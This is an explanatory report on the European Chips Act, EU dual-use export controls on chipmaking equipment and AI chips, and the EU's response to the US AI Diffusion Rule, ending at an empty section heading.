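# The European Chips Act and the EU's response to US chip export controls

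## Europe's place in the chip industry and how the EU controls exports

Semiconductor chips are small pieces of silicon that process or store data. The European Union depends on other countries for many of them, especially those that run artificial intelligence (AI). American companies sold 96 percent of the AI chips bought in the EU in 2024, according to the *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published with its plan for a new chips law. Yet the factories that make those chips, most of them in Taiwan, need printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

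The EU passed the European Chips Act in 2023 to make more chips in Europe, with a goal of 20 percent of world production by 2030. Since 2022, the United States has restricted which chips and chipmaking machines China may buy, and has pressed its allies to do the same. In January 2025 it issued a rule that put 17 EU countries in a lower tier for access to AI chips, but it withdrew the rule that May.

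The EU makes less than 10 percent of the world's chips, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). A footnote explains that the figure counts only the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU, so it excludes plants such as Intel's in Ireland and presumably includes what European companies earn from factories elsewhere. World chip sales are projected to grow from $796 billion in 2025 to $1.51 trillion in 2026, mainly because of AI hardware, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026).

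### How a chip is made, and by whom

The first step in making a chip is design, in which engineers lay out its circuits with electronic design automation software. Three suppliers held over 75 percent of the market for this software in 2024: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, part of the German group Siemens. The European Commission warns that US export controls could reach Siemens EDA too, because Siemens got much of the technology by buying an American company, Mentor Graphics. Almost nobody in the EU designs leading-edge chips for mass production.

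A factory, or fab, then builds up the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The industry names each generation of manufacturing process by a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Newer processes have smaller numbers, but the number no longer measures any part of the chip. Leading-edge chips, here those below 5 nm, pack in the most transistors and perform most AI computation. Mainstream chips, which the Commission defines as 28 nm and above, come from older processes and go into cars, industrial machines and power supplies.

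Many chip designers have no fabrication plant (fab) of their own and hire a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs. In 2023 Taiwan had 77 percent of the world's foundry capacity at 7 nm and below, and South Korea had the other 23 percent. Intel's plant at Leixlip in Ireland can start about 35,000 wafers a month on a 3 nm process, but Intel uses that capacity for its own products. To catch up, Europe would need leading-edge fabs, which can cost $20 to 30 billion each and have to run near full capacity to pay for themselves. That is hard to achieve without orders from local chip designers.

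In mainstream chips, Infineon in Germany, NXP in the Netherlands and the French-Italian STMicroelectronics are strong in sensors, power chips and microcontrollers (the small computers inside a washing machine or a car's brakes). European fabs match much of what European industry needs at 40 to 90 nm. China's share of the industry's capital spending rose from 6.8 percent in 2012 to 42.3 percent in 2024, raising concern about a glut of mainstream chips. Europe has no significant production of memory chips, which AI data centres need in huge numbers.

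Europe's great strength is in lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern on a chip. They shine light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 or 193 nm, and the best of them, immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. By exposing the same layer several times, a fab can use immersion DUV to make chips down to about the 7 nm generation, though this takes more steps and spoils more chips. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, and ASML is their only maker. Both kinds matter for export control, because a country that cannot buy EUV machines can still make fairly advanced chips with immersion DUV.

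EU suppliers hold about 92 percent of the lithography market. In the wider market for wafer-processing equipment, the European Commission puts the US share at about 40 percent, Japan's at 28, South Korea's at 24 and the EU's in single digits. Those figures must exclude lithography, since ASML is one of the world's largest equipment makers, but they show that Europe leads in only a narrow part of the market.

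An ASML machine is also useless without supplies from elsewhere. Japanese firms make around 90 percent of the light-sensitive coating, and two of them, AGC and Hoya, make about 93 percent of the blanks for EUV masks. Two European firms, Merck of Germany and Air Liquide of France, sell over half of the advanced chemicals that fabs use to deposit layers a few atoms thick. China dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips, and has required licences to export them since August 2023.

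The last step is packaging, in which a plant cuts up the wafer, seals each chip in a case and tests it. China and Taiwan have 58 percent of the facilities that do this work under contract, and none of the 20 largest contract packagers has its headquarters in the EU. Relying on packaging abroad can disrupt European industry, as happened in late 2025 with the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, which makes cheap, simple mainstream chips in Europe and packages many of them in China. After the Dutch government took powers over the company's decisions, China stopped the finished chips from leaving, and the disruption cost European industry an estimated €5 billion in lost output.

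### The EU dual-use regulation

Lithography machines can make chips for phones or for missiles, and EU law treats advanced machines as dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. The EU dual-use regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, sets common rules for exporting these items, but national governments decide whether to allow each sale.

Items on the common list, Annex I, need an authorisation, or licence, to leave the EU. The exporter applies to the authority of the member state where it is established, and the Commission has no vote on the decision. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) describes two companion lists. Annex II contains general authorisations, which are standing permissions to send certain items to certain destinations. Annex IV lists especially sensitive items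 that need a licence even to move between member states.

An item not listed in Annex I may still need a licence. Under Article 4, known as the catch-all, an exporter must have a licence once the national authority tells them that a particular shipment may serve a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or a military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who knows of such a use must report it. The European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) shows that 15 states, and Belgium in part, also require a licence when the exporter only suspects such a use, while 11 others, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, do not.

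Articles 9 and 10 cover whole classes of goods. Article 9 lets a member state put items on a national control list for reasons of public security or human rights. The state notifies the Commission, which publishes the list in the EU's Official Journal. Article 10 lets other member states require a licence for an item on that list if their authorities tell the exporter that the sale raises the same sort of concern. The trade newsletter WTTL reported that the first compilation of these lists included Dutch controls on chipmaking machines and Spanish controls on quantum computing. The barrister Maya Lester writes in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) that Finland had added a list covering high-performance chips by July 2026.

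### The Wassenaar deadlock and the 2025 update

National lists multiplied because the EU's common list, Annex I, had stopped keeping up. The EU normally copies the contents of Annex I from international groups of exporting countries. For electronics, the relevant group is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of some 40 states that agrees a list of sensitive goods by consensus. Shared lists are useful because a control works poorly if a rival supplier in another country can fill the order. But the forum's members include Russia, though not China. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments that wanted new controls on chip technology therefore needed Russia's consent, even though they were trying to cut Russia off from that technology.

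The European Commission wrote in the memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) that the export control groups had agreed few changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour. So the Netherlands, Spain, France and Italy introduced their own controls, and a legal commentary on Mondaq warned of a patchwork of rules inside the single market. The Commission shared this concern, and its *Recomendación (UE) 2025/683 de la Comisión* (April 2025) dealt with coordinating the national lists.

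The EU used its dual-use regulation to get round Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The regulation lets the Commission amend Annex I in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of international export control groups. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although Wassenaar itself had not adopted them. The Commission treated that as sufficient. Because this method requires agreement among all 27 governments, a single unwilling one could probably keep an item out of Annex I.

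The Commission adopted the update on 8 September 2025. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then had two months to object, according to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November and took effect the next day. Its new entries cover machines for etching and depositing layers, EUV masks and their protective films, cryogenic equipment, advanced AI chips and the more advanced immersion DUV machines.

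For AI chips the test is total processing performance (TPP), a measure borrowed from US rules: the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The EU entry begins at 6,000. A chip that does 750 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers lands exactly on the line. Nvidia's H100, at about 990 trillion on 16-bit numbers, scores some 15,800. Its predecessor, the A100, scores about 5,000 and escapes the EU entry, though not the American one, which starts at 4,800. (The Official Journal also offers 300 trillion operations at 16 bits as a way of reaching 6,000. That multiplies out to 4,800, and looks like a slip carried over from the US text.)

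For lithography the change lies in a constant. The old list already caught EUV machines, through an entry for any light source with a wavelength below 193 nm. Other machines it judged by a calculated resolution:

resolution = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and is 1.35 in ASML's immersion machines. The old entry set K at 0.35, which gives these machines a calculated resolution of 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nm. They therefore fell outside the entry, which covers only machines that reach 45 nm or finer. The new entry sets K at 0.25, which lowers the result to about 36 nm. The same machines now need a licence if their overlay, the accuracy with which they align one printed layer with the next, is 1.50 nm or better. Immersion machines with coarser overlay stayed off the common list.

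A further update to the common list, Regulation 2026/2288, took effect on 20 November 2026. It added equipment for EUV lithography, for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, and for cleaning single wafers, according to AEB's *Check your material master*, a notice from a vendor of export-control software. Denmark has also reduced the patchwork of national lists by dropping its own in favour of the EU one, as Lester (2026) reported in March in *Denmark adopts EU export control list and withdraws national control list*.

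### A machine leaves for China

Suppose a fab in Shanghai orders a machine for measuring the patterns on a wafer from a Dutch company, and the machine is on the Dutch national list but not in Annex I. The company has to apply to the Dutch government for an export licence, which the government can refuse. Neither the Commission nor any other member state can overrule its decision. If the machine were on no list at all, the Dutch authority could still require a licence under the catch-all, but only if it had reason to think the machine might be used for one of the weapons-related or military purposes in Article 4.

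Shipping the machine through Hamburg would not change much, because the country where the exporter is established decides on the licence, whichever port the goods leave from. But if the Dutch company sells the machine to a German dealer, who resells it to a buyer in Shanghai, the exporter is German, and the Dutch control list does not automatically bind German exporters. Germany can use Article 10 to stop the sale, but only if its officials learn of it in time and choose to act. German law does not require a dealer who only suspects a military use to apply for a licence.

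The Dutch government has one chance to stop the goods before they leave for another member state. Article 11 lets a member state require a licence for such a transfer when the seller or the authority knows that the goods will go on, unaltered, to a destination outside the EU for which a direct export would have needed a licence. This works when a dealer has named the final customer, but not when a buyer doesn't disclose a plan to export or decides a year later to resell. Listing the goods in Annex I closes the gap because every exporter in the EU then needs a licence, although 27 national authorities still decide on the applications and may judge the same customer differently.

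### US rules that reach foreign companies

The EU regulation governs exports from the EU. US law also has extraterritorial controls, which apply to goods that a foreign company ships from outside the US, mainly through two rules in the Export Administration Regulations.

The foreign direct product rule can require a US licence for goods that foreign factories make with certain US software, know-how or machinery, even when the goods contain no American parts. For example, a Taiwanese foundry that makes an AI chip on American etching machines may need a US licence to deliver it to a customer in China.

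Under the de minimis rule, US controls apply to a foreign product when American parts exceed a set share of its value. The threshold is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few, such as Iran and North Korea. Only parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination count. A German machine worth €1 million and bound for China therefore falls under US rules if it contains more than €250,000 of such parts. For some chipmaking equipment, Washington has set the threshold at zero, so a single controlled American component brings the product under US rules.

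## The European Chips Act, its 20 percent goal and the proposed replacement

During the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers ran short of chips, and German car production fell to its 1975 level. The European Commission responded in February 2022 with a package of measures. The main law in the package, the European Chips Act, took effect in September 2023 as Regulation (EU) 2023/1781. It has three pillars: research, factories and crisis response.

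### The three pillars

Pillar 1, the Chips for Europe Initiative, pays for shared research facilities. The largest share of the EU's money, €1.86 billion, goes to pilot lines, which are small production lines where companies and institutes can test a new process before anyone builds a factory that uses it. National governments are supposed to match that sum. The EU also set aside €400 million for an online chip design platform, €200 million for quantum chips, €136 million for advice centres in the member states and €550 million for a fund that invests in start-ups, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025).

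Five pilot lines now exist, but it is unclear how much European industry will benefit from them. *The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026), an appraisal for the European Parliament, reports a complaint from the industry association SEMI that the lines produce research results, which companies must then adapt to their own machines at their own cost. The auditors found a related problem in two earlier EU projects on advanced manufacturing, where chipmakers outside the EU were the main users of the resulting equipment.

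Pillar 2 covers factories but provides no funding of its own. EU governments normally need the Commission's approval to subsidise a company, because state aid can distort competition between member states. The Chips Act sets out when the Commission may approve aid for a first-of-a-kind facility, meaning a plant that offers something nobody has yet built, or committed to build, in the EU. The novelty can be a finer process, lower energy use or a new wafer material, so plants for mainstream chips can qualify. The company negotiates a subsidy with a national government, which notifies the Commission and, if the Commission agrees, pays from its own budget.

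Pillar 3 deals with shortages. It created the European Semiconductor Board, where the Commission and the member states share information about supply chains and watch for warning signs. In a severe shortage, the EU can declare a crisis stage. The Commission may then demand information from companies, buy chips on behalf of member states, and issue priority-rated orders. These orders oblige plants that have applied for and received a special label under pillar 2 to serve critical sectors first.

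### What the billions count

The European Commission and the auditors use several totals for the Act. The newest comes from the Commission's notice of 17 November 2026, *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*.

| Sum | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| €43 billion | Investment driven by public policy that the Commission announced in 2022 for the years to 2030, mostly from national budgets | European Court of Auditors |
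| At least €86 billion | The same €43 billion plus a similar amount expected from private investors | European Court of Auditors |
| About €4.5 billion | The part of the €43 billion that the Commission manages, directly or through a partnership with states and industry | European Court of Auditors |
| Over €52 billion | Public and private money committed to production facilities under pillar 2, as of June 2026 | European Commission |
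| Over €33 billion | Public and private investment in first-of-a-kind facilities with approved state aid, as of November 2026 | European Commission |

The Commission therefore manages about a tenth of the announced public money and a twentieth of the total. It can refuse a subsidy but cannot tell Germany or Italy what to build. It has not explained the gap between €52 billion and €33 billion, though the larger sum presumably includes plants going ahead without first-of-a-kind approval.

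The approved total has also grown little since late 2025. Lotito reports that the Commission, in an evaluation of the Act covering the period to the end of November 2025, counted 11 approved projects worth more than €32 billion. By November 2026 it had issued more than 20 decisions, but the total was only a little over €33 billion. Unless the Commission changed how it counts, the newer projects are small and most of the money is in a handful of big plants.

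### The 20 percent goal

In March 2021, before the Chips Act, the Commission proposed that the EU make at least 20 percent of the world's "cutting-edge" semiconductors, measured by value, by 2030. In 2022 the EU wrote this goal into the Digital Decade programme, a set of technology targets for 2030. The Commission then adopted it as the overall objective of the Chips Act.

The Commission had defined cutting-edge chips as those below 5 nm. Even at 5 nm, the only producers in 2020 were one company in Taiwan and one in South Korea, so the EU's share of cutting-edge production was zero. Yet the Commission gave the starting point as 10 percent and spoke of doubling it. The European Court of Auditors pointed out that the 10 percent was EU-headquartered companies' share of revenue across the whole chip industry, including design software, materials and machines.

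This makes the share a poor measure of whether the policy is working. Europe's share rises if ASML sells more lithography machines to Taiwan, even though Europe makes no more chips. The share may hardly move if a Taiwanese company builds a factory in Germany.

Even on this generous measure the Commission doesn't expect to reach the goal. In 2024 it forecast a rise from 9.8 percent in 2022 to 11.7 percent in 2030, as Euronews (2025) reported. The main difficulty is that the world market is growing too. In its June 2026 proposal for a new law, the European Commission put world chip sales at about $700 billion in 2025 and $1.6 trillion in 2030. Suppose Europe starts with a tenth of the market:

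- 10 percent of $700 billion is $70 billion.
- 20 percent of $1.6 trillion is $320 billion.

Doubling the share therefore means multiplying sales by about 4.6. The auditors likewise concluded that production capacity would have to roughly quadruple. Europe would need $160 billion in sales, 2.3 times as much as in 2025, just to keep its 10 percent share. The Commission told members of the European Parliament that EU production should more than double by 2030, but that growth would only roughly maintain Europe's share. The dollar amounts are only illustrative, because the official share covers software and machines as well as chips.

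European Parliament Research cites a newer industry forecast of $1.91 trillion for the chip market in 2027, well above the proposal's forecast for 2030. AI hardware accounts for most of the growth, and Europe makes very little of that hardware, so the 11.7 percent forecast now looks optimistic unless ASML's sales keep pace with the market.

The EU's position looks even worse when measured by factory capacity. Modelling in the Commission's evaluation of the Act, which Lotito summarises, projects that EU manufacturing capacity will grow by 38 percent by 2030. Capacity in the rest of the world is likely to grow at a similar rate, which would leave the EU with about 8 percent of the global total.

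### The auditors' report

The European Court of Auditors checks how the EU spends its money. Its April 2025 report covers EU chip policy from May 2013 to July 2024. The court's staff visited Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, interviewed officials and industry groups, studied ten projects in detail, and questioned ten companies and four research organisations that were among the largest recipients of public money.

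The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had made "reasonable progress" with the Act but was very unlikely to reach 20 percent. One problem was how the Commission had prepared the Act. Before proposing a major law, the Commission normally publishes an impact assessment, which compares alternatives and estimates their effects. It skipped this for the Chips Act and held no public consultation on the proposal, citing the urgency of the chip shortage. The auditors did not accept this justification, because many actions in the previous chip strategy, from 2013, ran only to 2020 and a successor was already overdue.

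That earlier strategy had also aimed to double European production. European capacity grew by 63 percent between 2012 and 2022, but capacity elsewhere grew faster, so Europe's share fell. The Commission never fully evaluated why, and the auditors warned that the Chips Act could fail in the same way.

They also doubted that the money was enough. ASML estimated in 2022 that Europe would need to invest $66 billion by 2030 to hold 8 percent of chip production and $264 billion to reach 20 percent. ASML has a stake in the estimate because it sells the machines that such investment would buy, but the gap is large, since the whole €86 billion is only about a third of the larger figure. Time was also short. A chip factory takes four or five years to build, so a plant approved in 2025 might produce its first chips in 2030.

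The auditors asked the Commission for an urgent "reality check" on the target during 2025. In its reply, the European Commission (2025) accepted this only in part and said it would do the check within the evaluation of the Act that it already had to carry out. It also said it had committed 85 percent of the budget earmarked for the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EU will not be able to produce 20% of world semiconductors*. That figure addresses the pace of spending, but the auditors' main point was that the budget was too small for the goal. In September 2025 the governments of all 27 member states sided with the auditors and called the target "unrealistic and too broad".

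### Dresden and Magdeburg

The Taiwanese foundry TSMC is building a plant in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which own 10 percent each. It will cost more than €10 billion, of which the German government is paying about €5 billion. The Commission approved the aid in August 2024. The plant should start production by the end of 2027 and will make chips at 28/22 and 16/12 nm, mainly for cars and industrial machines.

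Intel had a far more ambitious plan to build two leading-edge factories in Magdeburg for more than €30 billion, with about €10 billion in German subsidies. It announced the project in March 2022, postponed it in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. Intel was losing money and had too few outside customers for its newest processes. Germany had not paid out the subsidy, but the government had spent three years planning around the factories.

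Customers seem to have made the difference, since a subsidy lowers the cost of building a factory but does not bring in orders. Three of Dresden's owners are chipmakers or parts suppliers that need the chips the plant will make, whereas Intel would have had to find buyers for most of Magdeburg's output.

Magdeburg's cancellation also hurt the 20 percent goal more than the plant's size suggests. The European Court of Auditors had identified 13 actual or possible first-of-a-kind facilities, and only two of them would have made chips below 5 nm. Their chipmaker had already put both on hold. Dresden will be useful to European carmakers, but none of its chips are cutting-edge under the Digital Decade definition.

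### Nexperia and the crisis pillar

The Nexperia dispute of late 2025 was an early test of pillar 3. On 30 September, the Dutch government used a 1952 national law to intervene in Nexperia because it feared that the company's Chinese owner, Wingtech, would move technology and production out of Europe. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips within days, and European carmakers began to run short of parts that cost a few cents each.

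The EU did not declare a crisis stage, and doing so would probably have achieved little. Priority-rated orders can only take effect from 2028, as the auditors had pointed out six months earlier. Even if they had been available, the Commission could not have used them on a plant in China. Joint purchasing would have been difficult because carmakers have to test a replacement chip before using it in a car, and they were all looking for the same replacements.

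Better information might have helped before the dispute, by showing how many companies relied on one packaging site. But Lotito notes that the EU's monitoring draws mainly on customs data and chipmakers' reports, and has only patchy information about distributors and the companies that use the chips. Diplomacy eventually restarted shipments. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, after talks between Washington and Beijing, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

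Pillar 3 was designed with the pandemic in mind, when factories everywhere had more orders than they could fill. But Nexperia had enough wafers, and a foreign government was holding back the finished product. More packaging capacity in Europe or in friendly countries would protect against that better than emergency powers, though it takes years to build and costs more than packaging in China.

### Chips Act 2.0

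On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the Act with a new regulation, Chips Act 2.0. The proposal keeps the three pillars but tries to address the lack of buyers that Magdeburg exposed. A "demand forum" and "demand accelerators" would bring together chipmakers and the industries that use chips, so that many small orders could add up to one large enough to justify a production line. Public bodies would buy innovative chips early. When buying equipment for essential services, they could consider the security of its chip supply as well as the price.

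The proposed replacement would make state aid available to more of the industry by explicitly including chip design, specialised materials, manufacturing equipment, circuit boards and packaging in the definition of first-of-a-kind. It would also speed up permits. The European Commission calculates that the permitting and design phases of an advanced plant take 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing countries. If each year of delay adds 5 percent to costs, the extra time adds about €625 million to the cost of a €20 billion factory.

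The proposal's biggest new feature is a class of "strategic projects", which could combine EU, national and private money. The Commission's top priority is a plant for AI chips and other advanced semiconductors. It would be the first in the EU to combine leading-edge manufacturing with advanced packaging, which joins or stacks several small chips so that they work as one. Pilot production "could be envisaged" between 2030 and 2033, so the plant would contribute little or nothing to the 2030 goal. The Commission still presents the proposal as a way to help meet that goal.

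To prepare for crises, the Commission wants to support a platform, costing about €70 million, where companies share information about their supply chains. Companies that join would not have to answer the Commission's own requests for information. The platform would collect only aggregated data that is not commercially sensitive. That may limit its use in a case like Nexperia, since companies prefer not to disclose the name of a sole supplier. The Commission also plans a crisis manual by mid-2027, drawing on an exercise it held with member states in 2025.

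### Should Europe pay for leading-edge factories?

The argument for making advanced AI chips in Europe starts with their expected share of the market. European Parliament Research reports that AI-related components could make up more than 70 percent of the chip market by 2030. If Europe stays out, its share of the industry will probably shrink however well it does in car chips, and its data centres will depend on suppliers that a foreign government can cut off. A war or blockade around Taiwan would also stop most of the world's production of advanced AI chips. Private investors don't bear the full cost of that risk, so on this view governments should pay for some protection against it. The European Parliament took this side in January 2026, when it asked the Commission to put advanced AI chips at the forefront of the new law.

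Others would rather build on Europe's existing strengths. The pandemic shortages that led to the Chips Act were mostly not in cutting-edge chips. In a 2022 Commission survey, European companies expected to need mainly 65 to 90 nm chips over the next two years. The member states' declaration of September 2025 partly supports this approach. Alongside secure supply, it calls for "indispensability", which means keeping the production steps that the rest of the world depends on, as ASML does in lithography. That gives Europe bargaining power, whereas a single European AI-chip plant would still need American design software and machines and could still be subject to US export rules.

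The second case is stronger for the next few years because it rests on existing customers. The insurance argument is harder to dismiss over a longer period, but it depends on somebody buying the chips in peacetime. The Commission hopes that new European data centres, including its planned AI gigafactories, will buy them, but there is little evidence for this. Only seven companies answered the survey of industrial chip users for the evaluation, and Lotito found that the evaluation had no systematic estimate of how many chips of each kind Europe will need.

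The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality panel, rejected the first version of the impact assessment in January 2026. It passed a revised version in March with reservations, including that the Commission had not sufficiently analysed the risk of putting money in the wrong places.

A more immediate objection is that the proposal's budget covers only Commission staff and the €70 million platform. The European Commission says it cannot yet request money for the research programme and the strategic projects in 2028–2034, because governments and Parliament are still negotiating the EU's budget for those years. That is a fair procedural reason, but it leaves a plan for a factory costing tens of billions without a known source of funds. DIGITALEUROPE's *Priorities for the Revision of the European Chips Act* (2025) had asked for €200 billion of EU, national and private investment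 by 2035 and a separate semiconductor line in the EU budget.

Parliament and the Council must agree on the proposal before it can become law. In Parliament it has gone to the industry committee, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), updated on 20 November. The 2023 Act remains in force until the two institutions adopt a replacement.

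## The US AI Diffusion Rule and the Commission's protest

Even if Chips Act 2.0 passes and the Commission gets its plant for AI chips, Europe will import nearly all its advanced AI chips until at least the early 2030s. In January 2025 the US government set out to ration exports of these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January, a week before President Biden left office. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of the rule.

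### Which countries were in which tier

The rule required a US licence to send advanced data-centre chips anywhere in the world, but exempted buyers in favoured countries. It also extended the foreign direct product rule for these chips to every destination, so a Taiwanese foundry would have needed US permission to ship them to Warsaw.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the legal text in a database of AI laws, lists the United States and 18 partners in the top tier. Ten of them are EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Companies there could import unlimited chips without a licence after signing a certificate about how they would use them.

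The rule left the other 17 member states out of the top tier. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists them as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Austria, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Portugal and Luxembourg. NATO membership doesn't explain the split, since the top tier included Ireland, which is not a member, but excluded Poland and the Baltic states, which are.

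Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, were in the bottom tier, for which the bureau would normally refuse licence applications. Most of the world, including Poland, was in the middle tier, where the bureau would normally grant licences until a country reached its cap.

The top-tier exemption also depended on where a company's ultimate parent had its headquarters. A Czech company with a data centre in Frankfurt would have needed a licence, but a German company with one in the same city would not.

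### What the cap meant in chips

The rule set the cap in TPP, the measure of computing power that the EU later used in its own list of dual-use items. Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined score of 790 million from 2025 to 2027. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap works out as:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

That allowance was the total for the whole country over three years, not counting chips that had arrived before 2025. More powerful chips would have used up more of it, so the country could have imported only 25,000 chips that each scored twice as much as an H100.

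For comparison, when the Commission presented its plan in 2025 for AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running AI models, it planned for about 100,000 advanced chips at each site. That many H100s would have had a combined TPP of 1.58 billion, twice the cap. The United States could double the cap for a country whose government gave it security assurances, but a single gigafactory would have used all of the doubled cap.

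There were two ways to import chips without using up the cap. One was through small orders, which needed no licence as long as a buyer and its parent company together stayed below 26.9 million TPP a year. The bureau counted only licensed chips towards the cap, so these orders apparently would not have counted towards it.

A data-centre operator could instead get advance approval as a "validated end user". Companies from the top tier could apply for a universal authorisation, which let them build in most of the world. They could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

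Companies from the middle tier could apply for a national authorisation, which covered a single country and had its own, much higher limit. For these companies, the authorisation also required an agreement between their government and the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that chips for approved operators did not count towards the country's cap.

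| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One middle-tier country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country after giving security assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One operator with a national authorisation, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

A Polish gigafactory was therefore possible if Washington approved its operator. The operator would have had to meet US federal security standards, remove advanced Chinese chips from its supply chain and report its stock of chips twice a year. Even an authorised operator would have needed further US permission to train the most advanced closed AI models in Poland. Large American cloud companies already had the computing power and security staff to qualify, so the rule would probably have steered much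 of the investment in lower-tier countries towards them.

### Why Washington wanted limits

The bureau argued that advanced AI could help people without specialist training build weapons of mass destruction, and support cyberattacks, military operations and mass surveillance. It wanted to keep the most capable models and the largest groups of chips in places where it trusted the government and the operators.

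The United States also wanted to stop China from getting access to chips through other countries. A dealer can resell chips to a Chinese company, and a data centre can rent them to one over the internet. Capping a country's chip imports limits how much computing power can reach China by either route, even if nobody catches the dealer.

The rule also had a commercial motive. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The caps could have worked against this aim by giving countries that had used up their allowance a reason to look for another supplier.

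### The European objections

The Commission objected on the day the rule came out. In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the commissioners for technology and trade wrote that selling chips to the EU without limits was in America's own interest. They called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk", and pointed to close cooperation on security. They had already complained to the Biden administration and hoped to take the matter up with the next one.

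This answer was weaker on diversion than on trade. The EU's common export list did not include advanced AI chips until the Commission added them in November 2025. In January 2025, American rules already restricted the re-export of such chips from Europe to China, but the EU had no common licence requirement of its own.

Ahead of a debate in February, members of the European Parliament argued more specifically that the rule threatened the single market, in which goods and services are supposed to move freely, by dividing member states into tiers. In the certificate for top-tier buyers, for example, a German company had to promise not to pass its chips on to a company in Poland, or to a Polish-owned company in Germany, without US permission. It also could not rent them to a Polish company for training the most advanced closed models. EU law would have allowed both transactions.

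Poland's place in the lower tier was also hard to reconcile with its role in NATO, as the country hosts American troops. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE complained that the rule treated both EU members and NATO allies unequally.

Researchers feared that the rule could derail plans to train AI models on publicly funded European supercomputers, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). For many research projects the danger was probably smaller than it sounded, because the rule exempted small orders, such as those from universities and research organisations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU*. The exemption's limit of 1,700 H100s a year is high for a university, but the larger machines that Europe was planning would have run into the cap.

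### Withdrawal, and whether the protest mattered

The main requirements never applied because in May 2025, days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged diplomatic relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by the risk-research company Kharon.

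That last reason is the best evidence that the EU's protest had some effect, because it is close to what the Commission and Parliament had said. But the 17 EU countries were a small part of the roughly 120 that the rule affected. That week, President Trump was also visiting the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both outside the top tier, wanted large numbers of Nvidia chips.

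In *Europe joins protests against Bidens' AI chip sales restrictions*, Clarke describes the Commission as joining a protest by Nvidia and the US Semiconductor Industry Association. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales in every capped country, had called the rule "sweeping overreach".

Washington dropped the rule for every country, which is consistent with the new administration's different policy and strong pressure from US industry. Keeping the rule but moving the 17 member states into the top tier would have looked like a concession to Brussels. The protest may have helped, but nothing on the public record shows that the outcome depended on it.

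### Buying more chips, with conditions

The Trump administration turned towards selling American AI technology abroad. In July 2025 the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* ordered a national effort to get other countries to adopt it.

The following month the EU and the United States issued a joint statement on trade. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States would try to make the exports easier once those requirements were in place.

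These were statements of intent. The Commission can't order a French cloud company to buy from Nvidia, and the text set no deadline for the chip purchases. The security terms may matter more, because they made easier access depend on European rules that Washington found acceptable. The EU moved toward such rules in November 2025, when it put advanced AI chips on its common export list, though the member states had agreed to the change in May, before the trade deal.

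Meanwhile Washington eased its policy on China. In January 2026 it began to consider case by case whether to allow exports there of chips scoring below 21,000 TPP, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H100, which the Diffusion Rule would have rationed in Poland, is below that limit, so an American company might now get permission to sell it in China.

### A draft global rule and the November 2026 controls

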